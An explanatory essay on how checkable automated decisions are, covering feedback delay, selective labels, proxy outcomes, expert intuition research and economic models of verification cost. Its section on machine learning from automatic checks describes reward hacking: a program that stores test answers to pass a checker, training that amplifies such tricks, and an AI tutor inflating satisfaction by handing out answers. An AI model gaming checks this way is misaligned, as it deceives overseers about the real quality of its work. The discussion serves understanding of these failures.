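# Verifiability and automated decisions: how reliable automation is when its outputs can be checked late or never

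## What it means for an automated output to be checkable

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a case and produces an output, such as a score, a forecast, a category or a passage of text, that a person or another program acts on. Banks use these systems to screen card payments and loan applications, employers to sort job applicants, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and public agencies to work out who gets a benefit. All of these systems make mistakes, but tasks differ in whether anyone can find the mistakes, and how soon. A compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run, rejects a malformed line within seconds. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repaid. An employer that turns an applicant away never learns how that person would have done the job.

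Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply, completely and accurately someone can compare an output with the fact that settles whether it was right. Some AI researchers treat it as the best guide to where automation will succeed. Part of that view is true by arithmetic, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

### Errors, labels and proxies

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on machine learning, introduces the basic terms with the example of a spam filter. The filter gives each email a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the email is spam. A threshold turns the score into a decision. With the threshold at 0.5, emails scored 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the email scored 0.99 does. The ground truth is whether an email really is spam. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive, and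 a spam email in the inbox is a false negative. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and add false negatives.

Even with spam filtering, one kind of error is easier to find than the other. People notice spam in their inbox right away, but a job offer sent to the spam folder may go unseen until it expires, because few people look there.

When a user clicks "report spam", the click becomes a label, a recorded outcome that engineers can use to train or test the filter. People also click it on newsletters they signed up for and no longer want, so a message labelled spam may not be spam. The ISO/IEC 22989 standard, quoted in the Estonian technical glossary AKIT under *ground truth*, blurs this distinction by applying that term to the value attached to an item of data, though it warns that the value need not match the real world. It is clearer to use "ground truth" for the fact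 and "label" for the record.

Engineers might also train the filter on which emails people delete unread. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one they want to predict. Google's *Datasets*, a companion page, warns that a model trained on a proxy is only as useful as the connection between the proxy and that quantity.

### Five properties of verifiability

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, represents verifiability as a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which a machine can check whether an output is correct. A single number is convenient in a model, but at least five properties affect how checkable an output is, and a task can do well on one and very badly on another.

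Feedback latency is the time between an output and the arrival of its ground truth. Prati and de Faria (2026) give examples in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. A forecast can be checked when its horizon passes, a diagnosis after laboratory results arrive, and a loan decision when a default occurs months later. Card disputes have formal time limits. According to the payment company Adyen's *dispute timeframes*, a cardholder generally has up to 120 days to dispute a transaction, and in some cases 540, such as for travel or goods ordered well ahead. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists 120 days for Visa fraud disputes.

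Coverage is the share of cases in which someone eventually learns the correct answer. A lender, for example, observes repayment only on the loans it makes, a pattern statisticians call selective labels.

Some outputs take much more time and effort to check than others. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, contrasts a sudoku, which takes a while to solve and moments to check, with an essay, whose facts may take longer to check than the essay took to write. Preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests in advance makes each later check almost effortless. It is harder to reduce the effort of checks that need expert judgement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task separately from the cost of verifying the result. In that model, abundant computing power lowers the cost of automation, while scarce human time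 and experience limit verification.

Noise is how often the check itself gives a wrong answer. Software tests have gaps, and two supervisors may rate the same worker differently. If the mistakes are random, more checks will average them out.

More checks will not help if they measure the wrong thing. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list familiar cases where a proxy replaces the quantity of interest: loan default for creditworthiness, supervisors' reviews for job performance, and the cost of medical care for medical need. Nobody records the quantity of interest, so testing against the records cannot measure how far the proxy departs from it. They recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues that involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what concerns would remain. Those concerns are usually problems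 with the target, which better prediction won't fix.

The entries below roughly describe eight tasks. Except for the dispute limit, they are judgements about the ordinary case, and a lender that makes two-week loans would have a different entry.

| Task | Feedback latency | Cases whose truth appears | Cost of a check | Noise | Is the thing measured the thing wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling code | Seconds | All | Almost nothing | Very low | Partly: code that compiles may do the wrong thing |
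| Tomorrow's rain forecast | A day | All | Low | Low | Yes, closely |
| Screening a card payment for fraud | Days to months; usual dispute limit 120 days | Mostly approved payments | Moderate | Moderate: some victims never notice | Fairly closely |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Days to years | Mostly patients who get further tests | High | Moderate | Fairly closely |
| Granting a loan | Months to years | Loans granted | Low once the loan exists | Low | Partly: default also reflects later bad luck |
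| Hiring an applicant | Months to years | People hired | Moderate | High | Partly: reviews stand in for performance |
| Rejecting an applicant | Never, in ordinary business | None | Very high: the employer would have to hire the person | No check to measure | No outcome to measure |
| Writing a factual essay | Minutes to days | Claims that a reader looks up | High | Moderate | Partly: accurate facts can support a poor argument |

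A decision can do well on some of these properties and less well on others. Compiling code does best on four of them and only moderately well on the fifth. The outcome of a loan takes a long time to learn but is fairly clear once known. The same hiring tool can recommend one applicant and reject another, but the employer sees only how the first one performs. Verifiability therefore depends on how each decision affects the evidence and is not really a feature of the tool.

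### Late and never

It is tempting to treat "never" as a very long delay. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) does so, dividing label latency into immediate, delayed and infinite and describing the infinite case as a special case of delay. As bookkeeping this is fine. Prati and de Faria nevertheless keep two factors apart. For a case that arrives at time *k*, they write the availability of its label at a later time *t* as

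O_k(t) = 1[k + Δ_k ≤ t] × A_k

Here Δ_k is the delay, and the bracketed term switches from 0 to 1 once the delay has passed. A_k is 1 if a label ever comes and 0 otherwise. Setting A_k to 0 has the same effect as an infinite delay, but A_k is a separate factor because the bias is determined by the mechanism that withholds a label rather than by the label's timing.

If the delay in receiving labels is unrelated to the model and the outcome, an evaluation based on the labels that have arrived is accurate about the past, and waiting solves the problem. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI systems that retrieve documents, similarly finds that such delays slow detection by a statistical alarm but leave the test valid. Loan defaults don't meet this condition, because a borrower can default on a three-year loan in the third month but can finish repaying it only in the thirty-sixth.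 An early tally of settled loans therefore overstates the default rate.

Waiting will not reveal whether a rejected applicant should have been accepted. To find out, someone has to intervene, for instance by accepting a random sample of the people the system would refuse. Randomness helps because, as Prati and de Faria show, a randomly chosen subset represents the whole stream of cases, though the sample is smaller. If nobody checks any of the refused cases, any estimate of how the system performs on them rests on the model's own probabilities, and no one can validate the estimate.

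Predictions about the people a system selects can also be hard to check, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a school tutors a student because a model flagged her as likely to fail, and she passes. The model may have been wrong, or the tutoring may have worked. The school can't tell which, because it doesn't know how she would have done without the tutoring, which is what the model was meant to predict. Guerdan and colleagues call such outcomes decision-dependent.

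A late label can also become a missing one. In the setting of *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), an observer watches each case for a fixed period and never sees labels that arrive later. A bank that closed its fraud statistics after 30 days would not count any dispute filed on day 90.

Never checking an output is not always worse than checking it late. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests a model that passes some cases to an expert whose accuracy changes over time. The researchers degraded the feedback about the expert by delaying it, adding noise or leaving outcomes out. Delay did the most harm, because old outcomes don't reflect how an expert has changed, while the effect of occasional missing outcomes averages out. Even undamaged feedback added only a little accuracy, and some of that gain survived every kind of damage. Occasional gaps are a much milder problem than never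 seeing the outcomes for a whole class of cases.

### Three claims about checkability

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI systems improve fastest on tasks whose outputs a machine can check. He gives five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, asks for an environment in which a system can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Neither list includes coverage, which hardly matters in training because a developer can check every practice attempt. Real decisions, such as job rejections, can't be reset like practice attempts.

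The training claim would gain support if AI improved faster on machine-checked tasks than on equally hard tasks that people must judge, with similar money and data behind both. Equal gains would count against it. So would skill that carried over freely from checked to unchecked work, a possibility that Karpathy leaves open without much confidence. Wei points to benchmarks, most of which are easy to verify and have been solved by AI. But he also says that a benchmark would be unlikely to become popular if it didn't meet the first four of his conditions. If so, popular benchmarks mostly leave out the tasks on which slow progress would be visible.

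The reliability claim is that systems already in use make fewer errors where people can check the outputs soon. Lower error rates on quickly checked tasks, after adjusting for difficulty, would support it. A better test would shorten the feedback time on one task and see whether errors fell. Possible counterexamples include a ten-day weather forecast, which is always checked on schedule but is still often wrong, and a simple credit score, which might do well despite a three-year wait. The bigger obstacle is that nobody can calculate an error rate without ground truth. Where the truth never arrives, people can easily mistake a missing error rate for a low one.

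*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a ceiling on how reliable a language model can be at a task, and places formal proofs and fully specified code at the top. The paper uses "verifiable" to mean that the available information determines the right answer, whether or not anyone can check it soon. Medical diagnosis counts as "ideally verifiable" because more tests could settle it, even if those tests take a year. The result is therefore different from the reliability claim, which depends on when outputs can be checked.

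The detection claim is that errors go unnoticed for longer when checks come late or never. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk-scoring systems, cites earlier work by Souza and colleagues to support the point that a change in the underlying pattern is most likely to be missed during the wait for labels.

A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong makes 20 errors a day. If a fault raises the error rate to 5%, the system makes 50 errors a day, 30 more than before. If the correct answers arrive a day later, the fault has caused 30 extra errors by the time the first answers come in. If they arrive a year later, it has caused 30 × 365 = 10,950. The increase is equally clear in both cases once the answers arrive, because chance alone would usually move a daily count of 20 by only four or five.

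A fault can also cause more errors before anyone notices it if only some decisions can be checked. Suppose staff check a random 5% of decisions, 50 a day, and learn the correct answers the next day. They need 20 days to collect 1,000 checked cases, and the fault adds about 600 errors in that time, though a suspicious analyst would see hints sooner. Now suppose that all the extra errors are wrongful rejections, and that outcomes appear only for people the system accepts. The recorded error rate barely changes, and the fault keeps adding 30 errors a day for as long as the system runs.

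Part of the detection claim is therefore trivial, since nobody can compare an output with a fact that is not yet known. Other signals might expose a fault sooner, perhaps within weeks, but whether they do is an open question. These signals include complaints, an alert reviewer or a surrogate (an early proxy for a later outcome). The claim would gain support if faults took longer to discover where the correct answer is known late. It would lose support if people caught such faults quickly, or if faults that could be checked the next day ran for years because no one looked at the labels. However, the record leaves out faults that nobody discovered, and if the claim is right, these are concentrated where outputs are never checked.

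### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Accuracy on past records is the most common evidence about automated decisions and the easiest to read too much into. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a model can predict well without improving anyone's outcome, because the outcome also depends on what people do with the prediction. They mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely ignored its recommendations.

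Experiments with AI models can compare machine-checked tasks with judged ones, so they provide the most direct evidence on the training claim. To study how well people detect errors, researchers can plant errors in material with known answers and count how many the reviewers miss. But having known answers also makes the task unusual. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies often use tasks such as judging the nutrition in food, where no decision can alter the answer, while decisions in real deployments often change the outcome.

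Field trials provide stronger evidence about reliability than records of deployed systems do. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between a tool and the usual process, and a trial that accepts some people the tool would refuse produces outcomes that ordinary business never would. Without outcomes, an auditor can still send a hiring tool matched applications and find that it treats similar candidates differently, but cannot tell which candidate would have done the job better. Only the records of deployed systems, including appeals and public inquiries, can show how long a fault ran before anyone stopped it.

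## Theories of why checkability should matter

Psychologists were studying when to trust an experienced person's judgement long before language models existed. They separated two questions that people often combine under the word "checkable": whether the task contains a pattern to learn, and whether the learner finds out about mistakes. Later writers on machine learning and on the resources needed for checking concentrate on the second question and sometimes assume there is a pattern to learn.

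### How people learn from feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined it playing out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Kahneman studied errors of intuition, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted how the candidates later performed, but he went on feeling just as certain about each new candidate.

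Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues predict what happens next, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. For example, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews revealed real cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

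Feedback doesn't help when there is no pattern to learn. Philip Tetlock studied political forecasts for fifteen years and found that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, since history is too complex to forecast that far ahead, and quicker checking wouldn't have changed that. Stock traders get feedback from prices all day, but any public information that predicted a price would already have moved it. Majumdar's sense of "verifiable" is closer to Kahneman and Klein's regularity than to their feedback, since it depends only on whether the available information determines the right answer.

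An earlier review by James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. This is some evidence for the reliability claim, because a court judge or an admissions officer may wait years to learn how someone turned out. The lists can't show how much of the difference comes from feedback alone, though, because most of the occupations that did badly also involve predicting what people will do. Shanteau found that skill was associated with predictable outcomes and with objects that stay the same while the expert looks at them, and a sample of grain meets both conditions.

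Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman thought this mix of strong and weak skills helped to explain overconfidence. A financial analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements does well at them, then feels just as confident about long-term judgements, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. If so, colleagues may trust a reviewer's unchecked work because she has a good record on the part of the job that can be checked.

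Feedback can also arrive on time but be misleading. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" if people get accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading, which can leave them confident in inaccurate responses. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The physician didn't wash his hands and was spreading the disease from patient to patient, so his predictions kept coming true and seemed to confirm his method.

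Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, trace such errors to a mismatch between the cases someone learns from and the cases they apply the lesson to. They imagine a personnel manager who uses a test to choose applicants. If past and present applicants are alike, she can learn how well the test works, even if performance is noisy. She will go wrong if people with low scores never got the job, if the mix of applicants has changed without her noticing, or if the people she chose did well because the company gave them excellent mentors. A bigger sample reduces the noise but may not fix these problems.

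In Hogarth and colleagues' framework, delay does harm when conditions change in the meantime, so that the old applicants no longer resemble the new ones. Delay itself is not one of their cases. A wicked environment also does not always produce worse predictions than a kind one. They point out that, with enough noise, the manager could predict better from records that leave out everyone with a low score than from complete records.

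They also describe a small-scale case of the detection claim, in which an error can prevent its own correction. Managers who try a new process and get a bad result may drop it, and then they never collect the data that would show they had been unlucky. An overly favourable first impression doesn't last in the same way, because the managers keep using the process and see worse results than they expected.

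Software doesn't need feedback in quite the way people do. A loan officer has to connect a default with a decision she made three years ago, whereas a statistical model gets both from the same row of a database. Kahneman and Klein argue that such a model needs, among other things, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. It can have all of these despite a three-year wait, provided that lending conditions stay stable.

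The record of simple algorithms supports this. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, compared expert judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies and about as good in 65, and the experts did better in eight. Algorithms had some of their largest advantages in predicting job turnover and academic performance, which both take a long time to observe. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms do well on noisy tasks because they can detect weak cues and use them consistently. In one experiment, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test profiles, and a researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

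These results count against a simple version of the reliability claim, but they only compare software with people, and software that outperforms people can still be wrong often, as these algorithms were. Researchers also eventually learned the outcomes of the tasks studied, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where nobody does.

### How a machine learns from an automatic check

Karpathy argues that in the early 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down its rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers can now set a goal and let a training process search for a program that meets it, so he thinks the best predictor today is whether a machine can check that the goal has been met.

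The training process he has in mind is reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In one common version, a language model writes eight solutions to the same programming problem, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A checker runs every solution against a set of tests and gives it 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing solution is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the choices in the passing solutions become slightly more likely and those in the failures slightly less. The process then repeats with another problem.

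The model can learn without being shown a good solution or told how to find one, but only if some of its attempts pass and others fail. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that round.

Karpathy's three requirements correspond to parts of this cycle. The task has to be resettable so that the eight attempts can start from the same place, efficient so that there can be many rounds, and rewardable so that a program can score them. The five conditions of "verifier's law" are more detailed. If people disagree about what a good solution is, nobody can say what the checker should test. A noisy check rewards some bad attempts and penalises some good ones. Ranking helps because a pass or fail carries little information, although Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results also produces a graded score.

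Wei's remaining two conditions, that a check should take seconds and that many should run at once, are about speed. Each round of training starts from the model the last round produced, so rounds have to happen in order. If a round takes one minute, a developer can run 1,440 in a day. If each score takes a day to arrive, the same number of rounds takes almost four years, and if each score takes three years, it takes 4,320 years. Making more attempts at once gives the model more to learn from in each round but doesn't shorten the wait. Wei's example of a slow check is testing a novel diet, which would take years even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

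This argument is strong for learning by trial and error but much weaker for learning from records. A bank with ten years of settled loans can train a model on them immediately, although the delay means that the model learns from old loans.

The law is hard to test as worded. Wei writes that the ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but neither has a unit. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, so anyone defending the law could say that an unsolved task is impossible or will be solved later. More usefully, he expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by generating candidate answers and checking them. AlphaEvolve only had to solve that one problem, whereas a hiring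 model has to work on new applicants whom no one has checked.

Checking isn't always easier than doing, as Wei himself says. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, you more or less have to add them again. His claim that any layperson can quickly verify a website like Instagram seems too strong, since a visitor can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Checking is generally harder than making when the checker must handle anything someone might submit. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by requiring outputs in an easily checked form, such as a proof with every step written out.

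Even a fast, inexpensive check may reward the wrong thing. Suppose a checker tests a sorting program on ten lists. A program that just stores the ten sorted lists will pass, even though it can't sort any others. Training reinforces the attempts that pass, so it makes a rare trick common. If one attempt in 1,000 uses such a trick and one in 10,000 actually solves the problem, then ten of every eleven passing attempts are tricks. The danger is greatest on hard problems, because few attempts solve them. A checker that is nearly always right about ordinary work may therefore be unreliable in training, because training finds and reinforces the outputs that the checker wrongly passes.

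Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes the time people spend watching videos. A computer can count the minutes almost perfectly, but the count doesn't show whether viewers were glad they watched. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives a similar example, an AI tutor that raises students' satisfaction scores by handing them answers when they should be struggling with the problem. Experiments have measured this kind of gap between code that passes its tests and code that developers can use.

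It is less clear how far skill gained on checked tasks carries over to unchecked ones. Karpathy thinks that for unverifiable tasks developers must either hope for such carry-over or use weaker methods such as imitation, in which a model learns from examples of human work. Some carry-over is plausible. Writing a good legal brief involves reading long documents accurately and noticing contradictions, and a program could check both in practice exercises. But it also involves judging which argument will persuade a court, and the exercises might not help with that. Neither Wei nor Karpathy offers a measurement that would settle the question. If the carry-over is large, the training claim may describe which tasks improve first, but it is little help in predicting how far the improvement will eventually spread.

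Where no check exists, developers can also build one by collecting human ratings and training a second model to predict them. Each attempt at work that people would otherwise have to judge then gets a score within seconds, as machine-checked work does. But the score is a proxy, so the earlier points about tricks and sorting programs apply to it too.

An index that scores occupations by how far reinforcement learning could automate them would extend the training claim from tasks to whole jobs. One difficulty is that a single score for auditing would average checking accounts, which is easy to practise, with detecting fraud, which isn't. A high score would mean that developers could build good practice environments for much of the work, but not that an employer could tell whether the finished system was getting real cases right. A low score wouldn't rule out automation by other means, as lenders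 showed when they used past loans to build scoring models.

### The price of a check

So far the question has been what a system can learn. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, asks what happens once it is at work and someone has to decide whether to pay for checking. For a task *i*, they write the cost of verification as

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

t_fb is the feedback latency, and w is the opportunity cost of an expert's time, or what that time could earn elsewhere. S_nm is the stock of human experience, where "nm" stands for "non-measurable" because this experience comes from judgement that metrics don't capture. S_nm is in the denominator because an experienced expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it.

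The formula multiplies by the whole wait, not just the time spent checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu justify this by treating verification as a period of liability. For example, a venture capitalist may review a deal in an afternoon but remains responsible for it for years.

Each task also has a verification budget, B, the most anyone will pay to check it. The cost of automating the task, c_A, falls as computing power grows, and a firm automates once c_A drops below w. Comparing c_A with w, and the cost of checking with B, divides work into four zones.

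| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs B or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation costs less than w** | Safe Industrial Zone: machines do the work and people can afford to check it | Runaway Risk Zone: machines do the work and people can't afford to check it |
| **Automation costs w or more** | Human Artisan Zone: people do work that others can check | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that is hard to automate and hard to check |

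Suppose two tasks are both cheap to automate, an expert's time is worth $500 a day, experience is 5 on some scale, and the budget for each task is $1,000. If the first task's outcome appears after one day, checking it costs 500 × 1 / 5 = $100, and the task is in the Safe Industrial Zone. If the second task's outcome takes three years, or 1,095 days, checking it costs 500 × 1,095 / 5 = $109,500, and the task is in the Runaway Risk Zone. At these values, the dividing line is ten days. Bringing the three-year task within the budget would require multiplying the budget or the stock of experience by about 110, or finding a way to learn the outcome in under ten days.

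Automation can also move the dividing line by reducing people's experience. In the model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising it in simulations, and they lose it over time. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d, where T_m is the share of time spent on routine work, T_sim the share spent on simulated practice, and d the rate at which experience fades. With T_m at 0.4, T_sim at 0.1 and d at 0.1, experience is 5, as in the example. If machines take over most of the routine work and T_m drops to 0.1, experience falls to 2 and the dividing line moves from ten days to four. A task with a one-week wait is then no longer affordable to check, although the task itself hasn't changed. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the Missing Junior Loop because it begins when firms stop giving routine work to junior staff.

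The model is uncalibrated, so all of these numbers are invented. Without estimates of B or S_nm for any real occupation, we can't use it to tell which tasks are in which zone. Even the direction of one effect is uncertain. With w fixed, more experience makes checking cheaper, but the effect reverses if experts' pay rises faster than their experience, a case also covered in the paper. For example, if pay is proportional to experience to the power 1.5, raising experience from 4 to 9 makes checking 50% more expensive. Whether training more experienced reviewers would help therefore depends on how fast pay rises with experience, which the model doesn't estimate.

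The assumption that cost rises in proportion to latency is more important, and it doesn't fit several ordinary cases. Fact-checking an essay has almost no latency in the relevant sense, because the facts already exist, so the formula puts its cost close to zero. Yet checking 40 claims at five minutes each takes over three hours. The paper itself lists auditing every line of a huge AI-written program among the checks that cost too much, and that cost comes from labour. For a three-year loan, the formula errs in the opposite direction. It makes the loan 1,095 times as costly to check as a one-day task, although a clerk can read the result off a screen when the three years are up.

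It would be better to separate the labour from the wait:

cost of checking = w × h + e × t_fb

The working time the check takes is h, and e is the expected cost of leaving a possible error alone for another day. For the essay, h is large and t_fb is close to zero. For a single loan that the bank can't call back, h is small, and e is also small because the money is already at risk and waiting adds little to the loss. For a faulty rule that approves bad loans every day, e is large, and the cost grows in proportion to the wait. The original formula therefore works best for faults that keep producing errors and worst for one-off decisions.

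The formula also treats latency and experience as separate quantities, but they are linked if Kahneman and Klein are right that people build real skill only where feedback is good. Someone who has spent twenty years making ten-year forecasts may have very little of the experience that S_nm is supposed to measure. On slow tasks, the top of the fraction would be large and the bottom small, so the cost of a trustworthy check would rise more than proportionally with the delay.

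The formula gives an infinite cost for outcomes that never appear. Hiring a few randomly chosen applicants whom a tool would reject may be expensive, but the cost depends on wages and the damage a poor employee can do much more than on latency.

### Why people use outputs they can't check

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm can automate a task for less than the wage but can't afford to check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the firm often won't leave the task to people, because it gets the savings straight away while much of the harm comes later and falls on others.

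They use ϑ for the share of the harm from bad outputs that the firm itself has to bear. The firm spends more on checking until an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of its own losses. Suppose each extra unit of checking prevents $100 of harm to society, and the first unit costs $1, the second $2, and so on. Someone who cared about all of the harm would pay for 100 units. A firm that bears a tenth of it would pay for ten, and a firm that bears none would pay for none. They therefore expect to find expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, where the law makes firms pay for failures, and fewer of them where harm is spread thinly or comes late. For example, a rejected job applicant who never learns that a tool misjudged her can't make the employer pay for it.

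The paper also points out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the theory, but training data for these products was also plentiful, and banks had handed lending decisions to algorithms long before, despite the wait for repayment. Leaving outputs unchecked can be sensible, too. Nobody needs to verify a song recommendation. The model allows for this to some extent, because it measures the damage as

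X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

where L_a is the amount of automated work, s_v the share that people can afford to verify, and τ the degree to which the system does what people intended. With 1,000 tasks, 60% of them verifiable and τ at 0.95, the damage is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000, equivalent to 20 bad tasks. Unchecked work does no harm if τ is 1. But the formula also assumes that the 600 verifiable tasks do no harm at all, when human reviewers are known to miss errors.

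It is also unclear how much checking a firm needs. Catalini, Hui and Wu worry that human checkers can't keep up with a growing volume of machine output, and that checking every item will give way to sampling. A sample is enough for some purposes, such as estimating the error rate. If 2% of outputs are wrong, checking a random 1,000 will usually give an estimate between about 1% and 3%, whether the system produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. Most individual errors will go uncorrected, but the firm will know roughly how many there are. Volume is therefore a less serious obstacle than latency, since sampling three-year loans doesn't shorten the wait to see whether they are repaid.

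A firm may also hand the checking to another AI system, which costs far less than an expert. The paper warns that similar systems are likely to share blind spots. Suppose a system gets ten of every 100 outputs wrong. An independent checker that catches 90% of the errors lets one through. A checker with the same blind spots might catch only 40% and let six through. The firm's records would show four errors per 100 instead of nine, so the worse checker would make the system look better. More computing power wouldn't fix this, but people could detect it by checking a random sample, provided they can find out the right answers.

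Individual workers face the same kind of choice as firms. In a 2026 model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, small differences in workers' ability to check can change how much they delegate to AI. In an invented example, a worker takes an hour to write a report herself. Getting a draft from an AI system and checking it takes 15 minutes, but one draft in five is seriously wrong. If she notices, she spends an hour rewriting it. If she doesn't, she loses the equivalent of 400 minutes to the trouble that follows. Including these losses, her average time per delegated report is 95 − 68q minutes, where q is the chance that she notices a bad draft. If she catches 50% of bad drafts, the average is 61 minutes and she is better off writing every report herself, but if she catches 53%, it is 59 minutes and she is better off delegating every one.

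In that case, the people who delegate are those who check well. But suppose a missed error takes only 200 minutes of the worker's own time, because her employer or readers bear the rest. Each delegated report then takes her an average of 55 − 28q minutes, which is less than an hour whatever the value of q. She now does best to delegate every report even if she never catches a mistake, in which case one in five goes out seriously wrong.

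## Outcomes that are never observed: the selective labels problem

An employer can't check how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, because she never did it. Lenders face the same problem, as do judges who decide which defendants to jail before trial and doctors who decide which patients to test. By contrast, a worker who sends out an AI system's reports without reading them can still check them later. Economists and medical statisticians studied selectively observed data decades before machine learning researchers named the problem "selective labels".

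### What the records leave out

Call the outcome Y, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let Z be 1 if the decision allows someone to see the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, the records contain only the product

Z × Y

Z has the same role as A_k in Prati and de Faria's formula, except that here the decision determines Z. The product is 0 both for people who failed and for people whose outcomes nobody observed, so an analyst also has to record Z to tell the two groups apart.

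Hospital datasets often count untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies this practice. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test a random half of the first group and a random quarter of the second. The records will show the disease in 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. A model trained on these records will predict that people in the second group are half as likely to be ill, and may recommend even fewer tests for them.

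Recording past decisions doesn't solve the problem if those decisions depended on facts that the algorithm lacks. Suppose 200 applicants look identical on paper. A manager interviews them all and hires the 100 who impress her, of whom 80 succeed. Of the 100 she turned down, only 30 would have succeeded. A model trained only on the paperwork and outcomes of the people she hired will predict that applicants like these succeed 80% of the time. If the employer drops the interviews and hires on the model's advice, the success rate will be 55%. The employer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of success given the paperwork X, but the model has learned P(Y = 1 | X, Z = 1), the chance of success given both the paperwork and the manager's approval, Z = 1. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem in these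 terms.

In medicine, a similar error can make a test look better than it is. Suppose a quick test flags 70 of 100 people who have a cancer and misses 30. Doctors order a biopsy for all 70, but for only three of the 30. The hospital knows of 73 cancers, so in its records the quick test appears to catch 96% of them (70 out of 73), when it actually catches 70% of all 100. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on using heart traces to predict acute coronary syndrome, notes that medical statisticians have long studied this problem as verification bias, and cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

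An unobserved outcome may exist but be hidden, or it may never occur. A patient who never had a biopsy either has cancer or doesn't, and a hospital can find out by testing them. A refused borrower has neither repaid nor defaulted, and a lender can't learn whether they would have repaid a loan without making one. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both cases.

### A thousand applicants

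An employer receives 1,000 applications and uses a tool that accepts 100 people. Eighty of them succeed. The employer might report that the tool is 80% accurate, but that figure covers only a tenth of the tool's decisions.

A rejection is correct if the applicant would have failed. If all 900 rejected applicants would have failed, the tool made 80 + 900 = 980 correct decisions, and its accuracy is 98%. If all 900 would have succeeded, it made only 80 correct decisions, and its accuracy is 8%. The records are consistent with any accuracy from 8% to 98%.

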